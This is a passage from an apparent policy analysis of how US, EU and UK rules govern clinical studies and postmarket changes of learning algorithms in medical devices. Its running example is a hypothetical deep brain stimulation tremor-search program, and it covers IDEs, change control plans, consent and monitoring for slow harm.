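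Michigan State University advises IRBs to consider the proposed use of a device, not the device alone. This program runs on a tablet and is not an implant, but it would send untested currents into the brain, where they could start a seizure, so the risk is almost certainly significant. The team would have a much better case for the lighter rules if the program only chose among five settings the patient had already tolerated for weeks.

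### The application

The application must report all earlier clinical, animal and laboratory tests of the device, including unpublished results that count against it. The investigational plan must describe every increased risk to participants, explain how the team will minimize it, and justify the study.

The plan must also describe each change that the sponsor expects in the device during the study. This requirement dates from 1980 but suits learning algorithms well. A search changes the settings at every test but uses a fixed rule to pick them. The team can describe that rule as the device, including its model, its caution multiplier β and its hard limits, and treat the safe set as data. If the team wants to start the sixth patient's search from the first five patients' results, it should list that as an expected change.

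The study may begin 30 days after FDA receives the application unless FDA objects, or sooner if FDA approves it. According to eCFR, FDA can refuse if consent is inadequate, if the science is unsound, or if it has reason to believe that the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge do not outweigh the risks.

FDA may not refuse a study only because it doubts that the results could support a later marketing application, according to Citeline's *FDA To Re-Issue Draft Guidance On Investigational Device Exemption Standards*. This matters for a ten-person study, which is far too small to show that the algorithm's search works better than a clinician.

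An October FDA draft would require sponsors to file IDE applications for device trials through the agency's electronic template, after a transition of at least a year, according to The Priority Review's *FDA draft would require IDE applications for device trials to come in* (2026). FDA is taking comments until 28 December 2026.

### Trying an unfinished device on a few people

The team would probably propose an early feasibility study, in which a small number of people try a device before its design is final. FDA's *Investigational Device Exemptions (IDEs) for Early Feasibility Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2013) covers these studies. According to a review by two regulatory consultants in Endovascular Today (2026), FDA may accept less test data than it would for a pivotal study, the larger study that supports marketing, but the protocol has to reduce the risk in other ways, such as close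 monitoring and experienced clinicians.

The sponsor can postpone tests that would reveal little about basic safety, especially if the design is likely to change. But it should not start testing on patients while a laboratory test could still answer the question.

The sponsor justifies its choice of tests by setting out what the device must do, how it could fail, what is already known, and what gaps remain. Part of this justification might look as follows for the tremor search.

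| What the search must do | How it could fail | Protection during the study | Test before the first patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the patient's tolerance | Discomfort rises faster than the model assumes | Small steps, a stop button and a clinician's ceiling | Simulated patients with very steep responses |
| Avoid seizures | A seizure starts without any earlier discomfort | A lower ceiling, and no participants with past seizures | Review of seizures reported at similar settings |
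| Learn from the setting the patient received | The stimulator reduces a request without reporting it | The program reads the setting back before using the rating | A real stimulator connected to a simulated patient |
| Return to the usual setting on command | The tablet loses its connection | A separate controller in the patient's hand | Disconnection at random moments |

The protocol may select patients who are less likely to have a bad outcome or who have few other options. In a DBS search, these are different groups. Patients with stable settings can start from a safe setting and return to it, but they have little to gain. Those for whom ordinary programming has failed could gain more, but may have no setting that is both safe and useful. It seems right to begin with the stable group, because the first study mainly tests the safety rule.

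FDA has approved about 60 early feasibility studies a year since 2017, and more than 4,000 people have taken part. However, an article by consultants in Endovascular Today finds no clear evidence that the early feasibility program makes approval more predictable, and notes that FDA can still demand as much testing for these studies as for a pivotal study.

### What the closed-loop guidance covers

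FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices contains much more detail on design and testing, but it is not binding. It mainly concerns applications to market a device, although FDA notes that many of the recommendations can also support an IDE. It contains no specific recommendations on clinical studies or machine learning, although FDA does ask sponsors to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, and advises them to discuss learning algorithms with the agency. For implants such as neurostimulators, FDA warns that other issues may need attention, including long-term use.

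Under the definition, a device counts as closed-loop only if it uses feedback from a sensor that measures the patient's body. The tremor watch should qualify, but the definition excludes a search that relies only on the patient's ratings, even though such a search could cause the same harm.

The FDA groups hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the user. Patient hazards arise because patients differ from one another and because each patient changes with the time of day, other treatments and the progress of the disease. The FDA also asks how the algorithm's method differs from accepted care. For example, a clinician who programs a stimulator can notice slurred speech or a change in mood, but the tremor search algorithm receives only a tremor score and a discomfort rating.

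Device hazards include noisy signals, delays, and a difference between the output the algorithm commands and the output the patient gets. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that FDA added sensor failure and calibration drift to its list of hazards after manufacturers asked it to. Patients' ratings drift too, but the guidance does not treat a patient as a sensor, so a team that relies on those ratings would have to plan its own checks for drift.

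Use hazards come from users trusting automation too much. After 15 uneventful tests, a clinician may approve the 16th without looking at it. The FDA considers such errors hard to predict and recommends using clinical studies to collect data on how users respond to faults.

According to the advice on control algorithms, if a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour and the device adjusts it more often, the manufacturer should consider what the faster pace changes. The same concern applies to a search for DBS settings. Much of the evidence that these settings are tolerable comes from people who reached them slowly and kept them for months, so it is weaker support for a search that changes settings every few minutes.

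### Safety features and tests

FDA recommends that designers consider limiting the output, how fast it changes and its total over time, including any dose to which the body has not yet responded. It does not suggest general values for these limits.

It also recommends entrance criteria, which specify the information the device must have before it starts automatic treatment. The tremor search could require a same-day rating of the patient's usual setting, which would reveal a loss of tolerance since the last visit.

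The fallback mode has to allow for the user's reaction time. If a bad setting can do harm in seconds, a fallback that waits for the clinician to pick up the tablet is too slow. FDA also recommends a log of mode changes, user inputs and clinicians' interventions. When an algorithm is searching for settings, such a log would record refusals and early stops that can otherwise go unnoticed under supervision.

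Automation can also hide a patient's decline. A device may keep a measurement steady by delivering more and more treatment, so the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. FDA therefore wants the display to show both the measurement and how much treatment the device is delivering.

The guidance describes three kinds of testing before human studies:

- Animal tests should address questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot answer. The sponsor has to justify the choice of animal. For the tremor search, an animal could reveal seizures or tissue damage, but it could not rate its discomfort from 0 to 10.
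- In entirely virtual tests, a computer simulates both the patient and the device. The team can then try thousands of patients, including ones whose responses break the algorithm's assumptions.
- Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the real device to a simulated patient in real time. They can expose delays, lost connections and the silently reduced current in the table above.

FDA generally expects the simulated patient in the final evaluation to differ from the one engineers used to design the algorithm. This safeguard is important for limits that an algorithm learns, because its search will look safe on virtual patients built on the same assumptions.

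*Keeping the Patient in the Loop* (Lenz, 2022) noted that clinical testing was not a major focus of the draft. The final version refers manufacturers to general guidance on pivotal studies and to meetings with the agency. It therefore helps a team prepare for its first patient but offers little help in deciding how the algorithm's search should proceed on that patient.

### What IEC 60601-1-10 adds

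The FDA recommends developing closed-loop devices under IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for their controllers, or by an equivalent method. Under the standard, manufacturers specify how the controller should respond, identify what could disturb it, and test whether it still meets the specification under those disturbances. The standard also defines terms and covers fallback modes, alarms, logging and instructions for users.

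The specification uses measures such as response time, overshoot and steady-state deviation. Suppose an insulin pump is meant to bring glucose from 200 down to 120 mg/dL. If glucose dips to 112 before it settles at 123, the overshoot is 8 mg/dL, or 10% of the intended change, and the steady-state deviation is 3 mg/dL. Safe overshoot depends on the treatment, so the manufacturer has to decide how much is acceptable.

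These measures suit adaptation better than exploration, because a search has no target level to settle at and leaves good settings on purpose. The team would need its own measures, such as the share of tests above the discomfort limit, the largest excess, and the time from pressing the stop button to the return of the usual setting.

### Ethics review, monitoring and stopping rules

The IRB can approve the study, require changes or reject it. To approve it under part 56 of the same regulations, the IRB must find that the study minimizes risks and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge to be gained. It must then review the study at least once a year. Few board members will be able to judge whether β = 2 is cautious enough, so the team should express it as the chance that a participant has at least one unsafe test.

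Until both the IRB and FDA have approved the study, the investigators may ask people whether they are interested but may not request their written consent. Once the study starts, the investigators may use the device only with participants they supervise.

eCFR sets deadlines for unanticipated adverse device effects, which are serious harms that the plan did not predict in nature, severity or frequency. An investigator must report one to the sponsor and the IRB within 10 working days, and the sponsor must evaluate it immediately. If the sponsor decides that the risk is unreasonable, it must stop the affected part of the study within 5 working days of that decision and within 15 of first hearing about the effect. Restarting a significant-risk study takes new approval from both the IRB and FDA.

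These deadlines are far too long to protect a patient during a search. At the pace of the StageOpt experiment on grip, 15 working days would allow about 170 more tests. The protocol therefore needs its own stopping rules that can end the search after a single test.

The definition also gives the team a reason to predict how often possible harms will occur, not just list them. Suppose the plan predicts that 1% of tests will exceed the discomfort limit, or two of the study's 200 tests. The team could pause the study after the sixth test that exceeds it. If the prediction is right and the tests are independent, the chance of a needless pause is about 2%. If the true rate is 4%, the chance of a pause is about 81%.

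Real violations will probably cluster in a few patients, so they should be counted for each patient as well as for the whole study. A second violation in the same patient could end the search for that patient, and a single seizure should halt the search in every patient until the team understands the cause.

### Changing the algorithm during the study

The sponsor normally needs approval from FDA, and from the IRB where appropriate, before it changes the investigational plan. There are exceptions for emergencies and for changes that do not affect participants' safety or the soundness of the study. The table shows how these rules apply to the tremor search.

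| Event | Likely procedure |
|---|---|
| The algorithm admits a new setting under the approved rule | No new approval, because the device is working as described |
| A clinician departs from the protocol to protect a patient in an emergency | Act at once and report to FDA within 5 working days |
| An engineer corrects a display fault discovered during the study | Notify FDA within 5 working days, if the fix does not significantly change the design |
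| The team makes a minor wording change to the consent form | Include it in the annual report |
| The team lowers β from 3 to 2 or raises the current ceiling | Get approval first |

The change to β is the easiest to misjudge, because it may involve editing only one number in a configuration file. For a treatment setting that only just qualifies as safe, it raises the model's estimated chance that the setting is unsafe from about 0.1% to 2.3%. This alters the risk that FDA and the IRB accepted, even though an engineer might call it tuning.

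### The rules in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a study of an implant whose algorithm adjusts treatment needs authorization from the national authority, and it cannot go ahead if the ethics committee has given a negative opinion. To make a substantial change during the study, the sponsor must generally wait another 38 days. If the device is already approved for sale and the study uses it for its approved purpose, the sponsor may only need to give 30 days' notice, even if the study adds burdensome procedures.

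In Great Britain, under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, the manufacturer notifies the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and may proceed if the agency does not object. The EU and the UK have been revising their device laws, so these procedures may change.

ISO 14155, the international standard for good clinical practice in device studies, covers how to design, conduct, monitor and report them. It does not replace permission from a regulator. Endovascular Today notes that the standard recognizes early feasibility studies, which should make it easier to run one in several countries. FDA can accept the results of a study done abroad if it followed good clinical practice, including independent ethics review and consent.

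| Rules | Who reviews the study | Usual wait | Who sets a limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, significant risk | FDA and an IRB | Up to 30 days | Nobody in advance; FDA and the IRB weigh risks against benefits |
| EU, implant | National authority and ethics committee | 45 days after the authority accepts the application as complete, or 65 if it consults experts | The sponsor, in the study plan |
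| Great Britain | MHRA and ethics committee | 60 days | Nobody in advance; the MHRA can object |
| ISO 14155 | Not a form of permission | None | The sponsor, as a trigger for reassessing the risk |

### No rule sets a number

None of these rules sets a maximum probability that a test will be unsafe. The EU regulation comes closest, because it requires the study plan to define a risk threshold and the degree of distress, and both to be constantly monitored. But the sponsor proposes the threshold, and the authorities judge it case by case. Even in cancer trials, where designers commonly accept a stated rate of serious side effects, there is no single legal maximum for that rate.

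A single numerical legal limit on risk would be too strict for some searches and too lenient for others, because the acceptable risk depends on the kind of harm and on the patient's alternatives.

The main drawback is that sponsors learn little from one another's cases. According to the eCFR, FDA normally does not disclose that an investigational device exemption (IDE) exists until it approves the device, unless the information is already public. A team planning a new search therefore usually cannot look up what risk FDA accepted in the last one. FDA could help by publishing examples that leave out sponsors' names and give the accepted risk of each kind of harm over a whole search instead of a single test.

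### Is a search only ordinary programming?

Clinicians adjust stimulator settings by trial and error without an investigational device exemption (IDE). The team might argue that its program does the same thing, because it is meant to help the individual patient rather than produce general knowledge, stays within the stimulator's approved range, and leaves the choice to a clinician.

The argument has some merit because US law leaves doctors largely free to use marketed devices as they judge best for a patient. The Belmont Report of 1979, a founding document of US research ethics, also classifies care as practice rather than research if it is designed solely to help an individual patient and has a reasonable chance of success.

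**Individual benefit.** A search can test a setting that is predicted to be worse than one the patient has already tried, as it did in the tremor example near the beginning when it chose 4 mA over 2.5 mA with κ = 2. Such a test can still serve the patient, who takes the risk but also benefits from a better choice later. It doesn't serve the patient if the result cannot improve their treatment, as when researchers add evenly spaced tests to compare two algorithms or continue after the patient is satisfied. A good check is whether the clinician would run the test if nobody else would see the result.

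The approved range applies to the stimulator, and the program that searches for settings is new. The range is also much weaker evidence of safety for a particular patient than limits a clinician has recently tested on that patient.

Clinicians have a choice if they see each proposed setting, understand why the program chose it and have time to refuse. They have no choice if the program applies settings automatically, and in practice they have none if they approve a setting every minute without knowing whether it is expected to help the patient or only to provide information.

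A team cannot claim that it seeks no general knowledge if it plans to publish its results or use them to improve the program for others. Even without such plans, a study of one person may still need an investigational device exemption (IDE), because eCFR defines an investigation as research on "one or more subjects" to determine a device's safety or effectiveness, and does not mention general knowledge.

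| Case | Individual benefit | Approved range | Clinician choice | No general knowledge sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician uses marketed software that suggests settings | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The university's ten-patient study | Fails for tests that only serve the study | Fails for the new program | Holds if the clinician can refuse each setting | Fails |
| A company's new search runs at home overnight | Holds if it serves only this patient | Fails for the new program | Fails | Fails if the company learns from the data |
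| A hospital engineer writes a program for one patient | Holds | Fails for the new program | Holds if the clinician can refuse each setting | Holds |

Only the first case is clearly ordinary programming. The last is the hardest to classify because the hospital will probably have two aims. It can argue that finding one patient's best setting is treatment, but finding out whether the program works is an investigation.

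The hospital would have difficulty qualifying for an exemption under part 812. One exemption covers devices on the market before May 1976 and devices that FDA has found equivalent to them, but DBS systems go through full premarket approval. Another covers tests of a modification, but only if the tests put nobody at risk and are not meant to determine safety or effectiveness. The hospital should ask FDA before relying on either.

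According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has proposed that Congress create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues against both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

### What patients need to know about informative settings

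Part 50 of the US regulations requires researchers to tell participants a study's purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks, possible benefits and alternatives, and which procedures are experimental. For early feasibility studies, Endovascular Today says consent should also highlight the greater unforeseeable risk. When a program searches for the best settings, the way it chooses them is part of the experimental procedure, so it is not enough to say only that "the device will adjust your stimulation."

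The consent form could put it this way: "The program will sometimes choose a setting that it expects to be worse than one you have already tried. It does this because your response may help it find a better one." The team should also explain:

- how many tests the search may include, how long each lasts, and how far the current may go beyond the patient's usual setting;
- the chance of harm over the whole search, not just in each test;
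- that the program uses the patient's own ratings to set the limit, so understating discomfort can lead to stronger stimulation;
- that some harms, such as a seizure, may come without any warning discomfort;
- which tests could improve the patient's own treatment and which serve only the research;
- that the patient can stop at any time, return to the usual setting and continue with ordinary programming.

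Patients also need to agree in advance on what happens if the stimulation affects their judgement, because someone who is becoming manic may insist that the search continue. Before the first test, the patient could name a relative or clinician with the authority to stop the search.

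## What an approved device may change without new approval

Once a device is on sale, the rules for clinical studies no longer govern its ordinary use, but the device goes on changing. Suppose FDA has approved the tremor search from the previous section. Three kinds of change can follow:

- **A new output from an approved rule.** The search moves a patient from 2.5 to 2.8 mA.
- **A setting retuned for one patient.** A clinician lowers the patient's ceiling from 4 to 3.5 mA because their speech has worsened.
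- **A change to the algorithm itself.** An engineer lowers the caution multiplier β from 3 to 2 in every copy of the program.

Normally, only changes to the algorithm need a new submission to FDA, and not all of them do. For a device that went through full premarket approval, such as a DBS system, the manufacturer generally needs permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. For a device that FDA cleared as equivalent to an existing one, such as many insulin dosing programs, a new submission is needed only for a change that could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in what the device is for.

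The categories are harder to tell apart when software does the retuning. The Omnipod 5 recalculates its background insulin rate at every pod change, but each new rate is an output because the formula was part of the device when FDA cleared it. A stimulator that retrained its model on one patient's recordings would be closer to a new algorithm for that patient. A useful test is whether the manufacturer's original submission described how the number could change and showed that the device stays safe across the whole range.

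### Getting permission in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let FDA authorize some algorithm changes before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer may later make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan exactly. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that plans are optional.

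The current advice for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the December 2024 version in August 2025. The revision removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025). The substance seems unchanged, since *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan, types of change and six example devices in the August text. The finer details below come from the December version.

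Suppose the tremor company wants to use data from past patients to give each new search a better starting model. Its plan would have three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists each change and its expected effect. The company might propose to retrain the starting model once a year and cut the average search from 16 tests to 12, without changing β, the current ceiling or the maximum step. FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

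The *modification protocol* describes how the company will make and check each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and the delivery of the update to users. The company must keep its test data separate from its training data.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, if the plan also allowed shorter waits between tests, each change might be safe alone, but together they would leave less time for a delayed side effect to appear.

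### Why the pass marks are hard to set for treatment

Suppose 5% of searches now include a test above the patient's discomfort limit, and the company wants to show that the new model raises this rate by less than 2 percentage points. Even if the new model is as safe as the current one, the company would need about 1,470 searches with each to have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual one-sided 5% level.

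A company that makes software for reading scans can test a new version on thousands of stored images with known answers. The tremor company needs new or simulated patients for its tests because, as with the sepsis policies, past records don't show how patients would have responded to settings they never received.

FDA recommends comparing each update with both the previous version and the original device. If each update were compared only with the previous version and allowed to be 1 percentage point worse, five updates could add 5 points of risk without any of them failing the test.

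If an update fails its test and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company must record the result and not install the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable but needs monitoring, because an unsafe update with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

Departing from an authorized plan generally makes the device illegal to sell. Changing the plan itself usually takes a new submission.

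### Automatic and local changes

The plan must state whether software will install each change automatically or a person will review it first, and whether the change will be the same on every device (global) or different for particular hospitals or patients (local).

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Engineers approve a retrained model and send it to every pump | Engineers approve a model retrained for one hospital |
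| Automatic | A shared model learns from all users and updates every pump | Each stimulator retrains itself on its own patient |

A plan can include any of the four combinations. For a local change, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify it. The manufacturer also has to state how often updates will happen, which can range from once a year or less for a mostly locked device to continuously.

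FDA writes that it "may be helpful" for manufacturers to set "boundaries or guardrails" on automatic updates, but it does not suggest values or list what the boundaries should cover. It recommends discussing the details with the agency first, and particularly encourages early discussion of plans for implants and other high-risk devices.

For a device that adjusts treatment, the plan needs to limit the total change from the authorized version as well as the size of each update. Otherwise, software that may raise a dose multiplier by 2% a week could double it in 35 weeks and nearly triple it in a year. The plan also needs a hard output limit that the learning software cannot change.

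Local changes can also make it unclear who is responsible for the result. The FDA Group reports that Mosaic Clinical Technologies has petitioned the FDA to clarify whether a model that combines images and language needs clearance if its maker expects hospitals to fine-tune it on their own data. The same question would apply to a dosing model that each hospital retrained, and the consequences would be more serious if nobody tested the final version.

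### The ventilator example

Only one of the guidance's six examples is about choosing treatment settings. In it, software recommends settings for a ventilator, in hospital or at home, and a healthcare provider programs them into the machine. The settings include the tidal volume, the air in one breath, and the minute volume, the air in one minute. At 450 mL a breath and 14 breaths a minute, the minute volume is 6.3 litres.

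The manufacturer originally had too little data on patients with one condition. Its plan allows it to retrain the model for those patients at individual sites, to reduce the variability of the two volumes to within a stated percentage.

In the first scenario, the manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires, including against patients' outcomes and adverse events. It updates the labelling and installs the model only at the sites concerned, without needing to make a new submission.

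In the second, the manufacturer makes the same type of change but has to use a different reference standard (the benchmark for a correct answer) from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change and the retrained model might be just as good.

The table adds some other changes to these two, following the guidance's general rules.

| Change | Inside the plan? |
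|---|---|
| Retrain for the named condition and pass every test in the protocol | Yes |
| Retrain for the named condition but use another reference standard | No |
| Retrain for the named condition but exceed the permitted rate of adverse events | No; the manufacturer may not install it |
| Retrain for a second condition that the plan does not name | No |
| Let the software set the ventilator without a provider | No; this changes how people use the device and adds new risks |
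| A provider programs a different volume from the one recommended | Not a change to the device |

The outcome tests matter most in this example, because recommendations could vary by only a few percent and still all be 100 mL too high, which can injure the lungs. But a single site will have too few patients with the condition to measure the rate of adverse events reliably. Combining sites would give a better estimate, but it could hide a problem at one of them, and the change was meant to fit each site.

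The example also keeps a provider between the algorithm and the patient. None of the six covers software that retrains itself and then changes a treatment on its own, the case that matters most for stimulators and pumps.

### How much of a plan is public

FDA says its examples are hypothetical, and the guidance names no real device with an authorized plan. To see what FDA has accepted for a treatment device, a reader would have to rely on the public summary of its approval or clearance.

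FDA recommends that this summary include the planned changes, the test methods, the performance an update must achieve, and how users will learn of the update. The manufacturer can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the full protocol may remain private.

The device's labelling should tell users that the device contains machine learning and has an authorized plan. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. It should not describe updates that the manufacturer hasn't yet installed, because users might think they already have them.

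For a treatment device, the most useful number to publish would be the largest increase in harm that an update may cause and still pass. Without it, a clinician who is told that version 5 "met its acceptance criteria" can't tell whether those criteria allowed 1% more patients to be hurt or 10%.

### The position in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer of an implant such as a brain stimulator needs approval for any change that could affect the implant's safety, performance or conditions of use. The approval comes from a notified body, an independent organization that certifies devices. Older devices can stay on sale under their previous certificates for a transitional period, unless the manufacturer significantly changes their design or purpose. As adopted in 2017, the regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's plan.

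The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

The Act also requires developers of learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort what the system learns next. A stimulator could easily have this problem. If it wrongly estimates that a patient can tolerate no more than 3 mA, it will stop testing higher currents and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

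As adopted, the Act applies these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, manufacturers do not yet have to comply in late 2026.

The AI Act's exemption for planned changes will remove only the need for a new assessment under that Act. The same change may still need a notified body's approval under the device regulation.

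### Why slow harm is hard to see

A plan moves part of the safety check from before the change to after it. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor adverse events and performance as they install updates, look for groups of patients who do worse, and consider when to return to an earlier version. EU device law requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents, even if none is serious.

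Complaint monitoring works best when harm rises suddenly. If a faulty update reaches every pump at once, complaints will jump within days, and the manufacturer will know which update to suspect. The sensor and software recalls described earlier each involved an identifiable product or version.

Individually tuned devices change on different days and in different directions. Suppose 2,000 people have self-tuning stimulators, and about 20 of them (1%) normally have a serious adverse event each year. The manufacturer investigates if 29 or more people have one in a year, which would happen in about 3% of years even if nothing were wrong. The table shows how often the manufacturer would notice a real problem.

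| What happens during the year | Expected events | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk jumps by half on the first day | 30 | 60% |
| Risk climbs steadily and is up by half at the end | 25 | 24% |
| Risk triples, but only in 5% of patients | 22 | 9% |

These figures assume that doctors report every event. If they reported only half, both before and after the change, the alarm would be even less reliable.

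A small group with a large increase is the most worrying case, and the most likely one if devices learn separately. The manufacturer can analyse that group alone only if it knows what the members have in common. Their devices may all have the same version number but behave differently. In the US, a new version or model needs a new device identifier, but that identifier can't record what each of thousands of copies of the software has learned since.

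Harm from the stimulator's learning can also be hard to recognize because Parkinson's symptoms worsen over the years. A doctor may attribute a fall to the disease when the learning contributed to it. Comparing patients' current condition with their past condition doesn't distinguish the effects of the disease from those of the learning.

Manufacturers could improve their chances in several ways:

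- **Count milder events.** If patients pause the device 200 times a year instead of having 20 serious events, the same steady climb would trigger an alarm more than 90% of the time. This only helps if pauses increase along with serious harm.
- **Keep a comparison group.** If some patients, with their consent, stay on the locked version, the disease should progress similarly in both groups.
- **Test every tuned copy on the same simulated patients.** A copy that now gives them much more current than the authorized version did deserves a check, even if its own patient has no complaints.
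- **Record the distance from the authorized version.** The manufacturer can then look for harm among the devices that have changed most.

FDA has not finished its advice on monitoring. Its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it is one of the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In August, FDA (2026) also asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

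### Should devices learn after approval?

The best argument for letting a device's algorithm keep learning is that patients change. Electrodes settle after surgery, diseases progress and medication changes, so a rule that fitted someone last year may now give too much or too little treatment. Clinicians can retune the device, but the patient may wait months for an appointment. Approval studies are also small and often exclude the patients who are hardest to treat, so some of the most useful data become available only after the device goes on sale. According to RAPS's *Experts*, Kathryn Drzewiecki, who leads a digital health policy team at FDA, said the agency is enthusiastic about change plans partly because AI can learn from real-world use.

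The argument for locking an algorithm is that the evidence for a device comes from the version researchers tested. Retraining can also change treatment for no good reason. Gottesman and colleagues, for example, reran their sepsis analysis on the same data and got mostly different recommendations. A clinician who knows how a device normally behaves can notice when something is wrong, but this is harder if that behaviour keeps changing.

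Both arguments are stronger for some parts of the device than for others. Learning is easiest to defend when the software chooses settings within limits that a clinician has recently tested, because a mistake there mostly makes the treatment less effective. Letting the software learn the limits themselves is much harder to defend. A sensible rule would let the software tighten a limit on its own but require a person to loosen one. This rule suits a stimulator's maximum current better than an insulin dose, which needs both an upper and a lower limit.

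Being able to restore an earlier software version makes learning safer, but if the patient's tolerance has fallen since that version last ran, restoring it could deliver a current they can no longer bear. The device therefore needs recently confirmed settings even when it runs older software.
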